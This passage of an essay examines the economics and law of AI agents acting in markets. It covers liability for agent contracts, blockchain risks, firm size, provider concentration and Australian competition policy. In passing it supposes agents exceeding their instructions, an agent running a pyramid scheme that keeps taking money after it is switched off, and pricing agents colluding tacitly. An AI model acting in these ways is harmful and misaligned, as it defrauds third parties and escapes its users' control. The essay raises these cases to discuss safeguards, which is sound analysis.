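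Users may also give their agents the wrong instructions. In *Markets, Agency, and Trust*, McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin describe a knowledge problem between a person and an agent, in which people often learn what they want only by seeing what they get, so a questionnaire can't reveal it beforehand. They study TESS, a system for local electricity markets in which thermostats, car chargers and water heaters bid for power according to their owners' settings. An owner may discover that the water heater's setting was wrong only when the shower runs cold. Kiesling therefore wants engineers to specify and test for trust as they do for safety, with ways to override the agent, safe fallback modes and records that people can audit.

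Allen also relies on Hayek, so he could hardly deny this. His best reply, also an inference, is to compare agents with what people have now, which may be an estate agent on commission or no trade at all. An agent with only a rough idea of its user's wishes can still do better than either. How accurate that idea must be depends on the transaction. As Shahidi and his co-authors point out, somebody selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things. The reply is therefore convincing for buying bags of flour but much less so for buying a home.

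### Who is bound by an agent's contract

Sooner or later an agent will agree to something its user never wanted, and the deal is not void merely because software made it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. It is harder to determine who pays when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

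Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent's authority determines whether the client is bound by what the agent does. A client is bound by what the agent had permission to do, including whatever the agent could reasonably think the task required. The client may also be bound if it made the agent appear to have authority. If a company gives someone the title of vice-president and a business card, a supplier can usually rely on that person's signature. An agent who spends $150 on a delivery after the client set a limit of $100 may owe the client the extra $50. This rule does not work for software, which has no money and cannot be deterred by a lawsuit, so the loss falls on the user, the seller or the developer.

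Riedl and Desai think ordinary online commerce already limits the damage an agent can do. A seller checks that the card is good before shipping, and the buyer's bank can often reverse a payment the buyer did not authorise. They mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. With a card, its user could at least dispute the charge.

A smart contract lacks this protection unless somebody writes it in. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that blockchains make AI agents more dangerous because no bank can freeze an account, undo a transfer or identify the customer. Money that an agent sends to the wrong address is usually lost for good. An agent told to increase its holdings might set up a pyramid scheme on a smart contract, which could go on taking victims' money after someone had switched the agent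 off.

The two propose testing agents before giving them access, limiting their spending, requiring a second signature or human approval for unusual payments, and developing reversible transactions and off-switches for contracts. They also present the case against their own position, which is that blockchains leave a public trail, authorities can police the exchanges where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the issuers of the main dollar-linked coins can freeze funds.

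Judging from his chapter with Lane, Allen could answer that most of these safeguards are private rules that users can write into their contracts. Tom and Ana could use a delayed payment and an arbitrator, as Mei could for her flour. If this raised Tom and Ana's enforcement cost from $5 to $12, their gain before the cost of checking the agents would fall from $22 to $15, and the trade could still be worthwhile. But an arbitrator, an off-switch and a power to freeze funds all bring back human discretion, as the rescue of The DAO did.

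Someone also has to answer for the agent when its user disappears or cannot pay. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering every agent to a person or company that is responsible for whatever it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent, and much of what an agent does under an instruction such as "go make $1 million" is unforeseen. Alternatively, the law could make the agent a legal person, as it did the corporation. The agent could then sue and be sued, but it would need assets that a court could seize.

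*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) borrows from both ideas to propose a blockchain registry with three levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status, with limited liability to encourage owners to sign up, though courts could set that protection aside. Full registration also requires the owner to post a bond through a smart contract and adopt a dispute procedure, set out in a contract that both people and software can read. Werbach expects these records to make insurance for agents possible without a government mandate.

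This is probably Allen's best answer on liability, and it fits his view of blockchain as a technology for building institutions, but some of the risk remains. If an agent with a $1,000 bond orders $5,000 of specially milled flour that its owner never wanted, limited liability could leave the mill $4,000 short. A mill that knows this will ask for a bigger bond or a higher price, which passes the cost of the agent's mistakes on to flour buyers.

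## Whether agents spread or concentrate economic power

Cheap and trustworthy agents could help small traders reach customers all over the world, or help a few large companies run more of the economy. Allen and colleagues expect a more open, global and complex economy, which could have either result, because openness does not determine how many firms there are, how large they are, or who has power over prices and access. In online retail, which is already open and global, a potter in Hobart can sell a bowl to a customer in Oslo, but she may have to sell it through a marketplace that sets the fees and decides whose bowls appear first.

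### Market costs and management costs

On Coase's theory, agents that find suppliers, agree terms and check deliveries for pennies should make firms smaller, since companies could buy more work from small specialists. But Coase also noted that inventions can cut the cost of management. The same software can read reports and flag late deliveries for managers, which could let firms grow larger.

Suppose a furniture shop would pay a driver $5,000 a month as either an employee or a contractor. Arranging contractors takes another $400 of the owner's time and managing an employee takes $300, so she employs him. If AI halves both costs, to $200 and $150, she still employs him. If it cuts the cost of arranging contractors to $100, she switches to contractors. If it cuts management costs more, she keeps the driver and may also hire the upholsterer whose work she now buys. *The Coasean Singularity?*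 also raises the possibility that firms will change what they make and what they buy.

Allen has worked on the management side of this comparison, co-writing the 2023 working paper *Large Language Models Reduce Agency Costs* with Berg, Nataliya Ilyushina and Potts. Davidson (2024) cites it in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* when he argues that delegating to a machine should not create an agency problem, because machines are not opportunistic. That argument is too simple if shadow principals influence the software. Davidson also identifies other costs, such as putting unspoken knowledge into words for the machine and finding errors in its code. But if he is even partly right, large firms benefit, because the cost of supervising people has always limited how much one company can run. A company that delegates to software instead could grow without hiring more supervisors.

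The number of employees is a poor test of whether market costs or management costs are falling faster, because a company that replaces its accounts department with software shrinks without buying anything else from the market. What firms buy, apart from AI, is a better test. Market costs are probably falling faster if firms buy in more of the work that agents can easily specify and check, such as translation or freight, while management costs probably are if firms that adopt agents bring such work back in-house.

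### Local knowledge and central control

Head offices also know too little about their branches, which is Hayek's knowledge problem on a smaller scale. Davidson argues that AI does not solve this problem for states or firms, because a machine can store information but some knowledge arises only when a person has to choose. He borrows an example from Kiesling, who cannot say what a can of sparkling water is worth to her until she is standing next to a free fountain at an airport or has just walked five miles on a hot day.

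Davidson adds an argument from the economist Murray Rothbard that planning inside a firm depends on outside markets. A firm that makes its own parts can tell whether this is profitable only by comparing its costs with the price of such parts on an outside market. If one firm owned every stage of production, there would be no such prices, and it could not make this comparison.

Davidson expects AI to bring more planning and less hierarchy, but is unsure whether this means fewer hierarchies or smaller ones. He also thinks AI is unlikely to produce entirely new institutions. This fits poorly with the book Allen, Berg and Potts published a year later, although their claim about new institutions concerns AI combined with other technologies. Part of Davidson's case is out of date because it relied on 2023 evidence that language models could not generalise beyond their training data. His sparkling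 water example holds up better because it is about when people form their preferences, which does not depend on how capable the software is.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, start from the same essay by Hayek and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They use Grossman and Hart's theory, in which the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. One of their examples is a café chain with a head office and two local managers. Each manager can make efforts that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A manager who owns her café has more reason to make this effort, because she can still profit from it if she falls out with head office. But if head office owns both cafés, it can coordinate them.

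The outcome depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when head office directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the share of the value of her effort that a manager could obtain without head office. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 comes from the rule for dividing the earnings, which gives what a manager could earn alone three times the weight of what she and head office could earn without the other manager. If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value alone, head office should own the cafés once coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60 per cent.

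This result assumes that head office can use what the managers know. If only the managers have that knowledge, a café is useless to head office without its manager, and the managers should own the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI turns much of this knowledge into data that head office can copy. For example, sales records can reveal which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream, something only the shopkeeper used to know.

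AI also lets head office keep track of more cafés. Suppose a chain has ten similar cafés whose managers could each obtain a fifth of the value alone. If head office can keep track of only two cafés, coordination must make effort 6.2 times as valuable before central ownership is certain to be better. If it can keep track of all ten, 1.24 times is enough. The two economists therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

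However, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the managers can deal with head office but not directly with each other. Part of their case for a central hub is that ten managers who all deal with one another need 90 links (counting each direction separately), while a hub needs only ten. If agents could handle the 90 links for pennies, the hub would lose much of this advantage. The model therefore leaves out the kind of cheap exchange that Allen's argument depends on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that their argument can reverse if head office's own knowledge becomes easy to pass on. For example, an independent café's agent might have as much information about suppliers as a chain's buying department.

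Their early evidence mostly concerns older information technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. The share of the four largest retailers rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

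These figures fit the prediction, but other changes, such as cheap imports, also helped the big chains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research in which firms that invested heavily in information technology grew more in sales than in headcount. These firms may have needed fewer people to run more of the business, or they may have bought more from other firms, as Coase's argument about cheaper markets would suggest.

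Even if companies become much larger, Davidson could be right that no company can plan a whole economy. A Walmart three times the size would still see market prices for nearly everything it sells. Davidson disagrees with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mainly about whether chains that use AI should still leave decisions about stock and prices to branch managers. If these chains take those decisions away from their branches and earn more as a result, this would support Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. If they lose customers to independent shops or hand the decisions back, Davidson's view of local knowledge would look better.

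### A few providers of agents

Even if firms become smaller, they may all depend on the same few agents. In *Fueling Concentration*, the law professors Agranat and Gal (2025) argue that a handful of providers could come to dominate the market for agents. They worry more about pooled bargaining power than about data, the focus of most warnings about concentration in AI, because they think newcomers can often buy data or do without it. An agent that shops for a million people can threaten to take all their business elsewhere, so sellers offer it better prices. Those prices attract more users, which further increases its bargaining power, and a rival with better software but few users cannot keep up.

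This power can extend across products. An agent that buys flashlights for some people and tomatoes for others can bargain with both groups' purchases when it deals with a retailer that sells both, such as Target. Competition law is badly suited to this. An agent that represents 20 per cent of flashlight buyers, 15 per cent of tomato buyers and 10 per cent of mug buyers doesn't dominate any of the three markets, but the retailer can hardly refuse to deal with it. The users have done nothing wrong either, since each chose the agent because it got good prices.

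Agranat and Gal suggest preventing any single agent from pooling too much buying or selling power, and removing barriers that keep new agents out. They admit the pooling may be hard to separate from the features that make an agent useful. They also accept that an agent representing many buyers can counter a dominant seller, though it may keep the savings.

Allen could reply, though this is an inference, that buyers can pool their orders without sharing a provider. Independent grocers already do this through buying co-operatives, and a smart contract could combine orders from the users of twenty rival agents. Agents from different companies would have to work together. Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, argue that the way agents communicate will determine how far AI widens access to economic opportunity. *The Coasean Singularity?* also treats as important whether agents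 work within one platform or across several. An agent confined to its owner's marketplace cannot take its users' business elsewhere, so the marketplace keeps its power over them.

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that differences in access to agents, and in what those agents can do, may create new imbalances of power. Anthropic's trial, in which the stronger model got better prices, is a small example.

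Agranat and Gal's argument implies that a large agent gets lower prices for identical goods than a small one running on the same model. If small agents get the same prices, or users can leave a large agent without paying more, pooled bargaining power is not what keeps the market concentrated. A high market share alone would not prove Agranat and Gal right, because people may prefer an agent that works better.

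### How long the change may take

Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their abilities, perhaps by many years. He compares agents to electricity and the petrol engine. A farmer in 1885 might have foreseen an electric light in the kitchen and a quicker trip to market, but the water pump and the tractor mattered far more. To get the most from a tractor, farmers needed new ploughs, larger farms, grain silos and mechanics, all of which took decades.

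Bryan applies this to a car maker that wants to buy a part from an outside supplier. In principle, agents allow much more detailed contracts, so the company should need to make fewer parts itself. But the agent has to learn from the staff what the part must do, and a worker who expects to lose out may hide how much the new part would help. Someone also has to sign the contract, and no human can understand one that runs to 20,000 pages. Bryan asks whether the person who signs it should be liable for it.

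Bryan's argument challenges the "acceleration" in the title of Allen, Berg and Potts's book, but it also implies that centralisation will be slow, because a head office that wants to run its branches by software faces the same reluctant staff. New companies have fewer old procedures to change, so if Bryan is right, they should benefit from agents first, and established companies should catch up only after they change how they buy and who may sign. If established companies gain just as quickly without such changes, institutions are less of an obstacle than he thinks.

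One or a few providers could still come to dominate the market for shopping agents early, since a household can start using an agent without reorganising anything. Regulators may therefore have to decide what to do about the providers before most of the benefits are visible.

### Competition rules for agents

Andrew Leigh, an Australian assistant minister whose responsibilities include competition, discussed this issue in a June 2026 speech to economists, *Competition policy for invisible agents* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He uses "invisible agent" to mean an AI system that acts for someone in a market, and he asks whose interests it serves. A shopper who asks for running shoes under $100 might be offered only shoes from shops that use the agent's preferred checkout system. A seller's agent might work out that a customer's fridge failed overnight and raise the price. Sellers might rewrite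 their listings to appeal to buyers' agents, and pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without anyone agreeing to it.

Leigh proposes four tests:

- **Loyalty:** firms disclose payments and affiliations that could influence an agent that claims to act for its user.
- **Contestability:** rivals can reach customers on fair terms.
- **Verifiability:** regulators and consumers can check how an agent behaves.
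- **Responsibility:** firms answer for the agents they deploy.

For the third test, he suggests that regulators send out their own shopping agents. The agents would request the same product at the same time for invented customers who differ only in, say, income or urgency, to see whether the price or ranking changes. These trials could also show whether large agents get better prices than small ones, as Agranat and Gal's argument implies.

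Leigh cites an estimate that ChatGPT has three-quarters of the chatbot market, and adds that people become more reluctant to switch as a model learns more about them. In a speech the month before, published by the Australian Treasury (2026), he said that large firms have the data, lawyers and budgets to test new systems for months. For a small business that has put its records and invoices on one platform, switching can feel like "moving house during a thunderstorm". The difficulty of switching, together with large firms' greater resources, weakens the hope that agents will favour small firms.

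Allen has made submissions to public inquiries on AI and competition policy, according to RMIT University. The fullest statement from his circle is a submission by scholars at RMIT and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). It cites an article by Berg as the work of "one of us", so Berg was one of these scholars, but it is unclear whether Allen signed it.

The scholars were responding to the Australian Treasury's *A new digital competition regime* (2024), which proposed rules that certain large platforms would have to follow even if no court had found that they had harmed competition. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had recommended a new framework in 2022, and in December 2023 the government accepted its finding that existing competition law was not enough.

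The RMIT and ICLE scholars think existing law is enough and that the ACCC should enforce it. They distinguish static competition, over prices in an existing market, from dynamic competition, to create new products and markets. A firm may be large because it innovated, and if it must share each new feature with rivals, it has less reason to invent the next one. They note that AI is already challenging traditional search engines, so rules written for today's platforms may soon be out of date. They also ask whether users should be able to take their chat histories and custom instructions to another AI service, and whether a model that promotes its owner's products is unfairly favouring them. They don't answer either question, but cite both as reasons for parliament to examine any new rules closely.

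Leigh partly agrees. He wants to use existing laws where they fit, and he warns that rules only large companies can afford to follow may protect those companies from competition. But he also worries that the market for the AI models behind agents may shrink from many competitors to one dominant firm, as internet search did, and he calls it complacent to assume that it would then be too late to act. Dynamic competition can explain how ChatGPT challenged Google, but it does not guarantee that a newcomer can challenge ChatGPT after users have spent years telling it their preferences.

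Allen's own premises give him a reason to care about switching. If agents are valuable because they use local knowledge, people need to be able to take that knowledge with them to a better agent. He might prefer a record that users control, perhaps on a blockchain, to a legal right enforced by a regulator, though this is an inference. Leading providers have little reason to offer such a record, because it would make it easier for their users to leave. The scholars' case for relying on existing law will be strong if users nevertheless move to better or cheaper agents in large numbers, but Leigh's concern about contestability will look justified if most stay with an agent after a rival has offered them clearly better deals.
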